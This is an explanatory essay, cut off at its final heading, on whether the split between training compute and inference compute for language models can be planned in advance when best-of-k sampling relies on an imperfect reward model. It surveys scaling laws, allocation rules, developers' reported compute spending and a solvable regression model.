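# Can the split between training compute and inference compute be fixed in advance when the reward model is imperfect?

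## The budget question and what "fixed in advance" can mean

A language model uses a large amount of compute once, during training, and a small amount each time it answers a question. More compute at either stage can improve the answers, but both stages draw on the same chips and money, so a developer with a fixed budget has to decide how much to put into each.

Suppose a team plans to train a language model on a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The team could double the training run to two trillion tokens and return the better model's single answer to each query. Or it could keep the smaller run, generate 20 answers to each query, and have a second language model pick one.

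The team has to set the length of the training run before the trained model exists, but the value of the 20 draws depends on what that model writes and on how often the second model picks badly among its answers. In *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, Halder and Pehlevan (2025) list how to divide compute between training and inference as an open question in the field, along with the related question of when more samples stop helping.

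### Terms

Training compute is the computation the team uses once to produce the model, here by processing one or two trillion tokens. In the solvable mathematical models, the number of training examples, n, stands in for it. Inference compute is the computation used to run the model. Writing 20 answers to a query takes 20 times as much compute as writing one. The number of samples per query is k, so the team's second option has k = 20.

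A reward model, also called a judge, verifier or checker, is whatever scores or accepts candidate answers. It can be a network trained on human preferences, a language model instructed to grade, or a suite of tests that a program must pass. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the reward model from the true reward, which is what the user wants, such as a valid proof or a helpful reply. A reward model is imperfect when its output can differ from the true reward, as when a program passes its three tests but crashes on a fourth input.

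Best-of-k means drawing k samples and returning the one with the highest reward. If the team's judge gives 19 answers a 6 and one answer an 8, the user sees the answer that scored 8. The procedure doesn't change the trained model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the reward model in this role as a reranker rather than a training objective.

The choice can also follow the reward more loosely. Halder and Pehlevan pick sample i with a probability proportional to $e^{r_i/T}$, where $r_i$ is its reward and T is the selection temperature. At T = 0 this is best-of-k, and at a very high T it is close to a random draw. Between two answers that score 8 and 6, a selection temperature of 2 returns the higher one 73% of the time. (Language models have a sampling temperature of their own, which governs how varied their outputs are. That is a separate setting.)

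Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k samples is correct. If each sample has a chance p of being correct, and the samples are independent, it equals $1-(1-p)^k$, so a model that solves a problem one time in ten has a pass@20 of 88% on it. Over a set of problems, the average p predicts pass@k poorly because difficulty varies. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, solves problems from the MATH benchmark of competition problems 27% of the time on average. If the problems were equally hard, its pass@10 would be 96%, but the measured solve rates give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

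### What each side of the budget costs

Nearly everyone in this literature uses the same approximation, which goes back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. A model with N parameters (the adjustable weights) performs about 2N operations to process one token, a multiplication and an addition for each weight. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change and costs about twice as much again, so a training token takes about 6N operations. For D training tokens, Q queries and answers of L tokens each, the total is

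$$C \approx 6ND + 2N \cdot L \cdot k \cdot Q.$$

In the team's case, training on the second trillion tokens would take 6N × 10¹² operations. If an answer runs to 500 tokens, the 19 additional samples take 2N × 9,500 operations per query. N cancels, so the two options use the same amount of compute after about 316 million queries, or ten months at a million queries a day. Sampling uses less compute only if the product serves fewer queries than that. This calculation does not determine which option gives better answers.

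The formula leaves out the judge's compute. Iyengar counts a call to a language-model judge as one generation and running tests as zero. By that count, the 20 verdicts raise the additional compute per query from 19 units to 39, and the team's break-even point falls to about 154 million queries. A smaller judge uses less compute, though the saving shrinks if it reasons at length before giving a verdict. In an example from *Scaling Evaluation-time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025), a 70-billion-parameter generator writes 1,000 tokens and a 7-billion-parameter evaluator writes 3,000, which adds 30% to the compute.

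It also leaves out attention, the part of the network that relates each token to the earlier ones. Attention's compute per token grows with the length of the text. Kaplan and colleagues drop this term because it was small for their models, but by their formula it equals the 2N term once the text is about twelve times as long as the model's internal width, or about 49,000 tokens for a width of 4,096. The omission is harmless for 500-token answers but not for models that reason over tens of thousands of tokens, and *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) adds terms that grow with the square of the answer's length.

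The number of queries has the widest range of these quantities. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, imagine 300 million users who each send one query a day for a year, at 1,000 tokens per query, for a total of 110 trillion tokens. Training a model the size of GPT-3 on the amount of data then thought best for it takes 3.5 trillion tokens, each requiring three times as much compute as an inference token. Training therefore takes about a tenth as much compute as the year's inference, or about a two-hundredth at k = 20. If a laboratory only wants to run its model on a few thousand hard problems, training takes most of the compute, and the laboratory can use an enormous k.

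Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, turn this into an exchange rate. They compare a model M times larger, trained on the same data, with a small model that gets the savings as additional inference compute. The small model can then multiply its inference compute by

$$M + \frac{3(M-1)}{R},$$

where R is the ratio of tokens generated in use to tokens seen in training. For M = 14, which is about the gap they tested, an R of 0.16 lets the small model spend roughly 258 times as much per query, and an R of 22 only about 16 times. They found that the small model with more inference generally did better on easy questions or at low R, and that on hard questions or at high R the larger model was often the better buy.

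### Generation and selection

For a system that returns one answer, two things have to go right. A correct answer has to be among the samples, and the reward model has to select it. Iyengar writes this as a product:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{a correct candidate exists}) \times P(\text{it is selected} \mid \text{it exists}).$$

The left factor is pass@k, which depends on the trained model and k but not on the reward model. An imperfect reward model lowers the right factor.

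Suppose someone asks a model for 17 × 24 and it gives three answers: 408, which is correct; 398, with a page of confident working; and 41. Three judges might score them as follows.

| Answer | True reward | Accurate judge | Harsh judge | Judge who likes long working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 408 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 398 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 41 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The correct answer, 408, is among the samples in every column. Best-of-3 returns it with the accurate judge and with the harsh one, whose scores are too low but in the right order. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves more generally that a reward model that ranks all outputs correctly is optimal for best-of-k, whatever scores it assigns. The judge that favors long working returns 398. Since 408 happened to come first, a system with k = 1 would have been right. Drawing two more samples raised the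 chance that a correct answer was available, but with this judge it led the system to replace the correct answer it already had with a wrong one.

Selecting less strictly by score reduces this problem. At a selection temperature of 0.2, the judge who likes long working selects 408 26% of the time, whereas under best-of-3 that judge never does. But the same temperature worsens the results with the accurate judge, who now selects 408 only 72% of the time. The right temperature therefore depends on how good the judge is, as does the right k.

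On real problems the gap between the two factors can be large. Iyengar reports that with enough samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, pass@k reaches 98%, while a majority vote over the same samples (return the most common answer) stays near 43%. The vote therefore finds the correct answer in about 44% of the cases where at least one sample is correct. Majority voting is a crude selector and a better one would do better, but a developer who had budgeted on the 98% would still have greatly overestimated the success rate. With a checker that accepts some wrong answers, success levels off at a precision ceiling as k grows. With a scoring model it can even fall, which is known as reward overoptimization.

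### Three senses of "fixed in advance"

The claim that the split can be fixed in advance could mean any of three things, and each is tested in turn below.

Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* argues for the boldest claim, that the best split is a constant share of the budget. Suppose a developer can cut training compute by a factor of $10^{\beta}$ and recover the lost performance by raising inference compute by a factor of $10^{\alpha}$. At the cheapest allocation, a tiny trade in either direction leaves total spending unchanged, which requires αI = βT, where I is inference spending and T is training spending. Training's share is then α/(α+β). If a tenfold cut in training requires a tenfold rise in inference, that share is a half. A developer who spends 1 unit on training and 100 on inference could instead spend 10 on each and get the same performance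 at about a fifth of the cost. If the tenfold cut requires a hundredfold rise in inference, training gets two thirds.

Epoch AI concedes that the argument assumes perfect foresight about demand. The argument also requires α and β to stay constant as the budget grows, which is less likely when the reward is imperfect. Once further samples no longer improve the returned answer, no increase in k can make up for a cut in training, so there is no finite α for the rule.

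A weaker claim lets the share vary, as long as a formula can set it from what the developer knows before the run starts: the budget, the expected number of queries, and coefficients fitted to earlier, smaller models. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, offer such a formula for models that answer each query once. They choose N and D to reach a given quality with the least total compute for training and use, and they state that the analysis assumes developers can estimate demand before training. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, add repeated sampling. Their laws, fitted to 106 small models, give the best model size, amount of data and k for a given training budget and a given inference budget per token served. A developer could apply these laws before training the model. But the laws take the two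 budgets as given, whereas Sardana, Portes and colleagues divide a single budget. They also measure success by pass@k, so they don't account for the reward model.

A formula that accounted for the reward model's error would need that error as an input, and the error depends partly on the trained model. Huang and colleagues define it as the average squared gap between the modelled and the true reward over answers drawn from the model in question. A different model writes different answers, and the same reward model may be worse at telling them apart. Question difficulty raises a similar problem, because Snell and colleagues measure it relative to the model that has to answer, and they note that estimating it takes a fair amount of inference compute. These problems don't rule out a formula. Developers forecast the loss of a model they have not yet trained from the losses of smaller ones, and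 they could forecast the reward model's error too if it changed with scale in a similarly regular way. Whether a formula can fix the split in advance depends on whether the error is that regular.

The most modest claim is that the developer can fix a procedure in advance and leave the numbers open. The developer trains the model, runs a pilot (a small labelled trial of the trained model together with its checker), and sets k from the results. In Iyengar's method, the pilot typically takes 8 to 64 samples per task, labels each one as correct or incorrect, and records the checker's verdict. A planner then fits the success formula to these data and picks the configuration with the highest predicted success within a cost limit. This is the most direct way to handle the checker's error, because it measures that error on the trained model's own answers. However, Iyengar takes the trained models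 as given and divides only the inference budget between models, samples and checks. A developer who relies on a pilot still has to choose the length of the training run by some other means, and has spent the training money by the time the pilot can begin.

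## Scaling laws that assume a perfect checker

A developer needs a formula that predicts error from training and inference compute to choose the length of a training run before any pilot is possible. Such formulas are easiest to find for a perfect checker. The system then succeeds whenever at least one sample is correct, so its success rate equals pass@k and extra samples never lower it. The split should therefore be easier to plan in this case than with an imperfect checker.

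### A constant share

Let T be total training compute (in this section T is not the selection temperature) and I the inference compute summed over all queries. Suppose that each kind of spending reduces error by a power law and that the two effects multiply:

$$\text{error} = c\,T^{-a}\,I^{-b}, \qquad T + I = C.$$

The exponents are elasticities. With a = 0.3, a 1% rise in training compute lowers the error by about 0.3%.

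At the best split, moving a little compute from one side to the other leaves the error unchanged. One more unit of training lowers the error by a fraction a/T, and one unit less of inference raises it by a fraction b/I. Setting a/T equal to b/I, with T + I = C, gives

$$\frac{T}{C} = \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

The total budget has dropped out. Two developers whose budgets differ a thousandfold should choose the same share.

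This is Epoch AI's rule, α/(α+β), in different symbols. In the product law, cutting training by a factor of $10^{\beta}$ multiplies the error by $10^{a\beta}$, and raising inference by a factor of $10^{\alpha}$ multiplies it by $10^{-b\alpha}$. These cancel when aβ = bα, so α/(α+β) equals a/(a+b). When α = β, training and inference again get equal compute. If half an order of magnitude of training (a factor of about 3.2) replaces a full order of magnitude of inference, then β = 0.5 and α = 1, and training gets two thirds of the compute.

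Under this rule, a bad guess about the split wastes little compute. Epoch AI works through a budget of 300 zettaFLOP (a zettaFLOP is 10²¹ operations) in a case where training should get two thirds. A developer who splits the budget evenly could have reached the same performance with about 283 zettaFLOP, so the mistake wastes less than 6% of the budget. One side should get ten times as much as the other only if α is ten times β or a tenth of it, and the exchange rates that Epoch AI reviews are far less lopsided. The rate also only has to hold near the allocation the developer chooses, not over many orders of magnitude.

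### A share that moves with the budget

The product law has an odd consequence, which is that enough inference makes up for any lack of training, however severe. An additive law avoids this:

$$\text{error} = \frac{A}{T^{a}} + \frac{B}{I^{b}} + F.$$

Here each kind of spending shrinks only its own term, and F is a floor that neither can reduce. At the best split the last unit of compute must again do equal good on both sides, so $aA/T^{a+1} = bB/I^{b+1}$, which rearranges to

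$$I = \left(\frac{bB}{aA}\right)^{\frac{1}{b+1}} T^{\frac{a+1}{b+1}}.$$

If a = b, inference compute is a fixed multiple of training compute, so training's share of the budget is constant. Otherwise the share changes with the budget. With A = B = 1, a = 0.5 and b = 0.25, training should get 45% of a budget of 100 units, 26% of a budget of 10,000 and 14% of a budget of a million. The training term shrinks faster, so at large budgets most of the removable error is in the inference term, and the next unit of compute reduces error more there.

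With the same exponents, the product law would give training two thirds of the compute at every budget, so knowing the exponents isn't enough to set the split. A steeper training exponent is a reason to spend more on training under the product law, but eventually becomes a reason to spend less under the additive law. Picking the wrong law does moderate damage in this example. At a budget of a million, a developer who gives training two thirds of the compute instead of 14% ends up with about a fifth more error above the floor.

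A developer can still plan the split in advance if the best share changes with the budget. If the developer has fitted A, B, a and b to smaller models, and the values hold at the larger scale, the two equations have one solution for any budget, which a computer can find quickly. The split is then "fixed in advance" in the weaker sense that it follows a known formula, though it isn't constant.

The floor F does not affect the best split, because it adds the same error at every allocation. It does affect whether more compute is worthwhile at all. If an imperfect checker's mistakes always added the same amount of error, that error would be part of F, and the planned split would still be best. The best split could change if the added error depends on T or I, for instance because training changes how much an additional sample helps.

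### Exchange rates from 2023

Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) looked for the exponents in published results on repeated sampling, mainly data from AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming contests. They used two measures, pass@k and the chance that a correct program is among ten that the system picks from its k samples. The second measure represents tasks where checking takes a lot of resources and most candidates never get a proper check.

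For each measure, they estimated a span, which is the range over which a developer can trade one kind of compute for the other at a marginal rate better than six to one. The span was about 3 orders of magnitude of training compute against 6 of inference compute when verification was easy, and 1 against 1.45 when it was hard.

Under Epoch's rule, these figures give training 67% of the budget when answers are easy to verify and 59% when they are hard to verify. These shares are rough because the rule calls for the local exchange rate, and the figures are averages over the whole span. The two shares are surprisingly close. Weaker selection mainly shortens the span, so a developer can usefully multiply inference by a million when verification is easy but only by about 28 when it is hard. Epoch AI says the most likely way for its equal-spending conclusion to fail is that the known trades "run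 out of steam" like this.

Villalobos and Atkinson had low confidence in the larger span because they had extended a fitted curve over twice the range of the data. On Minerva, a Google model for mathematics, pass@k itself stopped improving after a certain number of samples, and they thought AlphaCode might do the same with enough samples.

These numbers are now mostly of historical interest, because researchers have since worked out how pass@k varies with k. Roberts and colleagues cite 2025 papers by Brown and colleagues and by Schaeffer and colleagues for the finding that the negative logarithm of pass@k falls as a power of k. They also cite a 2026 paper in which Schaeffer and colleagues predict pass@k from pretraining compute. That paper forecasts how a given model will perform but doesn't address which model a developer should train.

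### The Train-to-Test laws

Roberts and colleagues take up that question with what they call Train-to-Test scaling laws. They start from the Chinchilla law, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022 and which has the name of a 70-billion-parameter model they trained with it. It predicts the loss of a model (a measure of how little probability it gives to the right text) from the number of parameters N and training tokens D:

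$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A_N}{N^{x}} + \frac{A_D}{D^{y}}.$$

E is the lower limit on the loss, and the other constants come from fitting the law to many small training runs. For a fixed amount of training compute, the law predicts the lowest loss at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Practitioners call a model overtrained if it was trained on many more tokens per parameter than that. An overtrained model is smaller than the model with the lowest predicted loss for the same training compute, so it takes less compute to run.

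The Chinchilla law has no place for repeated sampling, so Roberts and colleagues add a term:

$$L(N,D,k) = E + \frac{A_N}{N^{x}} + \frac{A_D}{D^{y}} + \frac{G}{k^{\gamma}}.$$

The loss is now the average of −log pass@k over the questions in a task, so it is zero if the system always succeeds. At k = 1, the new term is a constant and the law reduces to the old one.

The gain from sampling follows a power law because some questions are harder than others. On a single question with solve rate p, the chance that all k samples fail is $(1-p)^k$, which falls exponentially. Averaged over a mixture of easy and hard questions, the chance of failure falls more slowly. If solve rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, for example, the average is 1/(k+1), so at k = 10 the system fails on 9% of questions. If every question had the average solve rate of one half, it would fail on 0.1%. As k grows, the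 remaining failures are increasingly on questions with solve rates near zero, where each new sample helps very little.

Their second version of the law builds this in directly. It describes the spread of solve rates by a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, with a mean μ and a concentration ν. At low ν most questions are either nearly hopeless or nearly certain. Both numbers depend on the loss that the Chinchilla law predicts: μ through an S-shaped curve, ν through an exponential. The predicted success rate is then

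$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{B}\big(\mu\nu,\,(1-\mu)\nu + k\big)}{\mathrm{B}\big(\mu\nu,\,(1-\mu)\nu\big)},$$

where B is the beta function, a standard integral. The even spread in the example above is the case μ = 1/2, ν = 2, and the formula then gives k/(k+1).

The next step brings in cost. A training budget $C_{\text{train}}$ limits 6ND. An inference budget $C_{\text{inf}}$, measured per token served, limits 2Nk, so a model that uses the whole of it draws

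$$k = \frac{C_{\text{inf}}}{2N}$$

samples. A budget of 140 billion operations pays for one pass through the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model or for ten through a model of 7 billion. With both budgets used up, the first law depends on N alone:

$$L = E + \frac{A_N}{N^{x}} + A_D\left(\frac{6N}{C_{\text{train}}}\right)^{y} + G\left(\frac{2N}{C_{\text{inf}}}\right)^{\gamma}.$$

Only the $A_N$ term favors a larger model. The $A_D$ term grows with N because a larger model is trained on fewer tokens, and Chinchilla already balances these two terms. The last term also grows with N, because a larger model gets fewer samples, so the best N is smaller than Chinchilla recommends. The training compute this frees is used to train on more tokens.

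Roberts and colleagues fitted both versions to 106 checkpoints (saved models) with 5 million to 901 million parameters, trained on about 50 million to 120 billion tokens. They scored the models on eight simple tasks, four from existing benchmarks and four synthetic, because models this small can do little else. Both versions implied far more overtraining than Chinchilla does, and the Beta version implied the most.

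They then tested whether the laws hold outside the range of an ordinary scaling study. They fitted the laws only to 85 checkpoints from an earlier project, none of them heavily overtrained, and then predicted the results of overtrained models that they had trained themselves. The relative error was 2.8% for the version with the k term and 8.4% for the Beta version. Both versions' predictions were somewhat better than the actual results.

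They also compared actual models with the same budgets of 2.56 × 10¹⁹ operations for training and 2 × 10⁹ per token served. At that inference budget, a 37-million-parameter model gets 27 samples, while a 901-million-parameter model gets one. The best overtrained model won on all eight tasks. It also won on the three tasks where they fine-tuned the models on the task's own questions and answers, using either the whole text or only the answers. The case for overtraining was somewhat weaker after fine-tuning, which fits earlier evidence that overtrained models are harder to fine-tune.

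| Task | Best overtrained model | Best Chinchilla-style model | Break-even selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 49.9% (37M, k ≈ 27) | 27.3% (455M, k ≈ 2) | 55% |
| Simple reasoning (synthetic) | 57.9% (37M, k ≈ 27) | 18.4% (901M, k ≈ 1) | 32% |
| SciQ, further training on answers | 66.8% (84M, k ≈ 12) | 57.6% (347M, k ≈ 3) | 86% |
| ARC-Easy, further training on answers | 8.2% (37M, k ≈ 27) | 3.4% (455M, k ≈ 2) | 41% |

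The success rates in the table are the pass@k values measured by Roberts and colleagues. The last column divides the larger model's rate by the small model's, which gives a rough idea of how good a real checker would have to be. On LAMBADA, it would have to pick out a correct answer in at least 55% of the cases where the small model produced one, or the small model would do worse than the larger one. This assumes a perfect checker for the larger model too, but that matters little when it draws only one to three samples. For comparison, the majority vote in Iyengar's experiment managed about 44%, on a different model and harder questions. A poor checker would be enough for the small model on the synthetic reasoning task, but it would need a very good one on SciQ.

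Scoring by pass@k thus biases the laws toward small models with many samples, and the size of the bias depends on the checker. The formula's $G/k^{\gamma}$ term keeps shrinking as k grows, but real success levels off at a precision ceiling when the checker accepts wrong answers.

The laws also don't determine the split between training and inference compute. Roberts and colleagues describe the method as optimizing under a total compute budget, but their equations don't let a developer move compute between the two.

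A developer could add that step. If the model will serve M tokens over its life, the total compute is $C = C_{\text{train}} + M \cdot C_{\text{inf}}$. For each possible $C_{\text{inf}}$, the developer would use the remaining compute as the training budget and apply the law to find the best model and its predicted loss. They would then pick the $C_{\text{inf}}$ with the lowest predicted loss. With a perfect checker, the developer could compute the split this way before the training run, but they would need to know M and extrapolate from models with under a billion parameters.

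### Query volume

The number of queries, Q, is hard to know, and how much it affects the split depends on the scaling law. Each query gets I/Q of inference compute, so I/Q should replace I in the error formula. In the product law, this only multiplies the error by $Q^{b}$, so the best split of a fixed total stays the same. In the additive law, B becomes $BQ^{b}$, so more queries call for a larger inference share. For example, with a = b = 0.25, if an even split is best for the expected number of queries, getting ten times as many raises the best inference share to 61%.

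Even when the share is right, the plan can fail if more queries arrive than expected. Suppose the developer set aside enough compute for 20 samples on each of 100 million queries, and a billion queries arrive. The same compute now covers only two samples per query. On questions that the model solves one time in ten, accuracy then falls from 88% to 19%, even with a perfect checker. The developer can't recover compute already used for training, so it has to accept the worse answers, turn users away or buy more capacity.

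Buying more compute at short notice is expensive. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, links its recent results to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead. Its revenue grew fourteenfold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. It spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reports that Anthropic had secured $5 billion of capacity through short-term commitments, at significantly higher prices than under its multi-year contracts. Anthropic gave this as the main reason for its return to an operating loss.

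Demand also depends on how good the model turns out to be, so the training decision partly determines it. Epoch AI acknowledges that its argument assumes a developer knows the demand for its models at each level of performance. A better checker would not help a developer predict that demand.

### What developers spend

Epoch AI offered its equal-spending rule to explain why training a model seemed to take about as much compute as a year of OpenAI's token generation. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said that the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Models at the time were trained on roughly 10 trillion tokens, and each training token took about three times as much compute as a generated one.

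Better figures are now available. Epoch AI cites press reports that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute, $1 billion on research compute and $1.8 billion on inference in 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and development and half to inference. Epoch AI has also compiled figures for Anthropic from press reports, and for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai from their stock-market listing documents. The most recent split comes from Tom's Hardware's analysis of Anthropic's own filing.

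| Developer and period | R&D compute | Inference compute | Inference share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $4.0 billion | $1.8 billion | 31% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half | about half | about 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% |
| Anthropic, January–June 2026 | at least $5.9 billion | at most $2.4 billion for paying customers | at most 27% |

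In the last row, free access to Claude may account for up to $0.6 billion more, which would bring the inference share to about a third. The R&D figure includes Anthropic's internal use of Claude, some of which is inference too.

For three of the four developers, R&D and inference spending are within a factor of four of each other. Z.ai spent about 20 times as much on R&D as on inference. Epoch AI claimed only that neither side should exceed the other by an order of magnitude or more, which fits every developer except Z.ai. These figures are weak evidence either way because they measure something different from T and I.

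R&D compute includes experiments and abandoned attempts as well as the final training run in the formulas, and final runs account for only a minority of the spending (Epoch AI, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*). If this was also true at OpenAI in 2025, the company spent more than twice as much on inference as on final runs. Whether the experiments belong in T is debatable, because a developer needs some of them to produce the model, but many serve later models.

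Timing also distorts the comparison, because a year's accounts set spending on training the next model beside spending on serving the current one. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts compute spending growth at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. If a developer spent as much on serving each model as on training it, but served it a year later, its accounts would show an inference share of 20% at fourfold growth and 25% at threefold growth. Anthropic's 27% could therefore come from a policy of equal spending or from a quite different one.

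The shares may not reflect a free choice either. Anthropic's filing describes customer demand as larger than the compute available, so the company might have spent more on serving if it had had more chips. None of these figures separates compute used to draw more samples per query from compute used to answer more queries with one sample each.

Anthropic commits to its total compute capacity long in advance. Tom's Hardware quotes the filing as describing compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and Anthropic doesn't disclose how it divides that resource between training, research and serving. A developer with a shared pool can postpone part of the decision about how to split it between training and inference, but it still has to set the size of each training run before seeing any answers from the finished model.

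## A solvable model in which training changes the value of samples

The product and additive laws give sampling a fixed exponent, so ten times as many samples shrink the sampling part of the error by the same factor however well the model is trained. In *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail*, Levi (2026) works out a small regression problem in which that exponent rises with training. The problem has a perfect checker, so none of the effects below come from reward error.

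### The setup

Levi's Latent Instance Difficulty model describes a common form of fine-tuning in which a pretrained network turns each input into a fixed list of d numbers, its features x, and training fits only a linear head. The head multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to predict a single number.

Each input has a bell curve of right answers rather than one right answer:

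$$y \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(x\cdot\theta^*,\ \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau}\right), \qquad \tau \sim \text{Gamma}(\beta/2,\,1).$$

The vector θ* holds the ideal weights, and τ is the input's precision. The lower τ is, the more widely the answers scatter around their mean, and the harder the input. Under the Gamma distribution, the chance that τ falls below a small value t is proportional to $t^{\beta/2}$, so a small β means many hard inputs.

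Training fits the model's weights to one random answer for each of n inputs, using ridge regression (least squares with a small penalty on large weights). At test time, the model makes one prediction per input. The test then draws k fresh answers from that input's bell curve and counts a success if at least one is within a tolerance δ of the prediction.

This reverses the usual pass@k, where the model's answers vary and the target is fixed. Levi argues in an appendix that the swap changes only constants, but the argument has a gap because it gives the model's answers a random spread that doesn't depend on τ. This removes τ from the formula for success, along with the hard inputs that were supposed to produce the power law. The two versions match exactly if the model's answers have variance σ²/τ around its prediction and the target is the mean.

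### How error falls with training and with samples

The training error, $L_{\text{gen}}$, is the average squared gap between the prediction and the mean answer. Once n is much larger than the number of features, it follows

$$L_{\text{gen}}(n) \approx \frac{2\sigma^2}{\beta-2}\cdot\frac{d}{n},$$

so twice as many examples halve it. The formula needs β > 2, because otherwise the average noise in the training answers is infinite. With fewer examples than features, the error falls as a different power of n, and near n = d it has a temporary peak.

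To derive the sampling law, suppose first that training has found the ideal weights. One draw then lands within the tolerance with a probability of about $c\sqrt{\tau}$, where $c = 2\delta/(\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma)$. This probability is the height of the bell curve at its center times the width of the window. Given the Gamma distribution, the share of inputs with a success rate below s is then proportional to $s^{\beta}$. After k draws, the unsolved inputs are mostly those with a success rate below about 1/k, so the failure rate is proportional to $k^{-\beta}$. At β = 3, doubling k cuts the failure rate by a factor of eight.

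Two earlier papers make this part of the argument. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) derives the same kind of law from a Beta distribution of solve rates, and Levi's earlier *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) does so with the trained model held fixed. The new paper adds the effect of training.

With a finite n, the prediction misses the mean by some amount B, and the success rate of one draw becomes

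$$c\sqrt{\tau}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{B^2\tau}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The penalty for a miss grows with τ. For a miss of σ/2, the exponential factor is 0.88 at τ = 1 and about 4 × 10⁻⁶ at τ = 100. At τ = 100, the answers cluster so tightly that almost none fall near the wrong prediction. A poorly trained model therefore fails on inputs that would be easy for a well-trained one, and extra draws hardly help.

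Averaging over all inputs, Levi arrives at a sum of two power laws for large k:

$$\text{failure}(k;n) \approx A\,k^{-\beta} + A_n\,k^{-\gamma(n)}, \qquad \gamma(n) \propto \frac{1}{L_{\text{gen}}(n)}.$$

The first term comes from inputs that are hard for any model and the second from misses that training could still remove. At large k the term that falls more slowly dominates, so the curve has an effective slope of

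$$\beta_{\text{eff}}(n) = \min\{\beta,\ \gamma(n)\}.$$

This slope is the elasticity of failure with respect to samples. More training data raises the slope until it reaches β. After that, more training can only lower the constants in front.

The weakest step is the formula for the success rate of one draw, which holds uniformly only while τ stays within a bounded range. Small values of τ cause no trouble, because the formula gets more accurate as τ approaches zero. But the second exponent is about σ²/(τV), where V is the variance of the misses, so it shrinks toward zero as τ grows. Since the Gamma distribution allows arbitrarily large τ, no single positive γ(n) covers all inputs, and at extremely large k the failure rate should fall more slowly than the theorem predicts. Levi's proof sketch integrates only over moderate values of τ, where this problem doesn't appear.

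This matters less if we read β_eff as the slope over a limited range of k. Levi measures it that way in simulations, where it does rise with n and level off, and fits the rise with $\beta_{\text{eff}}(n) = \beta - \Delta/(1 + c_\beta n^{\nu})$.

### Dividing the budget

To find the best split, Levi gives each training example and each sample a price and minimizes

$$R\,L_{\text{gen}}(n) + \text{failure}(k;n)$$

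for a fixed total spend. R is a weight that the developer chooses. For a product with many users, the price of a sample has to cover one more sample on every query.

Write the training error as P/n and the failure rate as $\tilde{P}k^{-\beta_{\text{eff}}(n)}$. If both prices are one, so that n + k = C, the best split satisfies

$$\frac{RP}{n^2} \;+\; \tilde{P}\,k^{-\beta_{\text{eff}}}\,\beta_{\text{eff}}'(n)\ln k \;=\; \tilde{P}\,\beta_{\text{eff}}\,k^{-(\beta_{\text{eff}}+1)}.$$

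This is Levi's Proposition 4.5 with one term moved to the left. The right side is the benefit of one more sample, and the left side is the benefit of one more training example, which lowers the training error and also steepens the slope.

The logarithm measures how much a steeper slope is worth. Raising the slope by 0.1 divides the failure rate by $k^{0.1}$, which removes 37% of failures at k = 100, 21% at k = 10, and none at k = 1. A developer who plans to draw many samples therefore has another reason to train, as long as the slope is still rising. When Levi searched a grid of splits, the best ones had more training than would be optimal if the slope were constant.

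Once the slope has leveled off, $\beta_{\text{eff}}'$ is zero and the middle term disappears. Levi calls what remains the quasi-static balance:

$$\frac{RP}{n^2} = \frac{\tilde{P}\,\beta}{k^{\beta+1}}.$$

A summary of this rule in the paper gives the exponent on the sampling side as β_eff + 2, but differentiating $k^{-\beta}$ gives β + 1, which matches the paper's equation. With a slope of 1, a budget of 100 and all constants equal to one, the error raises training's share of the budget from 50% to 81%.

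The table applies the correct rule to other slopes, again with every price and constant set to one. The numbers are a worked example and don't come from Levi's paper.

| Slope of the failure curve | Budget of 100: training share | Samples | Budget of 10,000: training share | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 67 | 13% | 8,723 |
| 1 | 50% | 50 | 50% | 5,000 |
| 2 | 77% | 23 | 94% | 563 |
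| 3 | 88% | 12 | 98.7% | 131 |

A steeper slope makes samples more effective, but the best plan uses fewer of them. At a slope of 3, twelve samples already reduce the failure rate to about 0.05%, while the training error is still above 1%, so the next unit of compute is more useful in training. The additive law in the previous section behaves the same way.

The constants also affect the split, especially when the budget is small. Suppose that even a perfectly trained model succeeds on only about 10% of draws for an input with τ = 1 (c = 0.1). At β = 3, Levi's formula then gives a constant $\tilde{P}$ of about 4,500 instead of 1. Training's share falls to 36% at a budget of 100 and to 90% at a budget of 10,000.

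### Train first, then sample?

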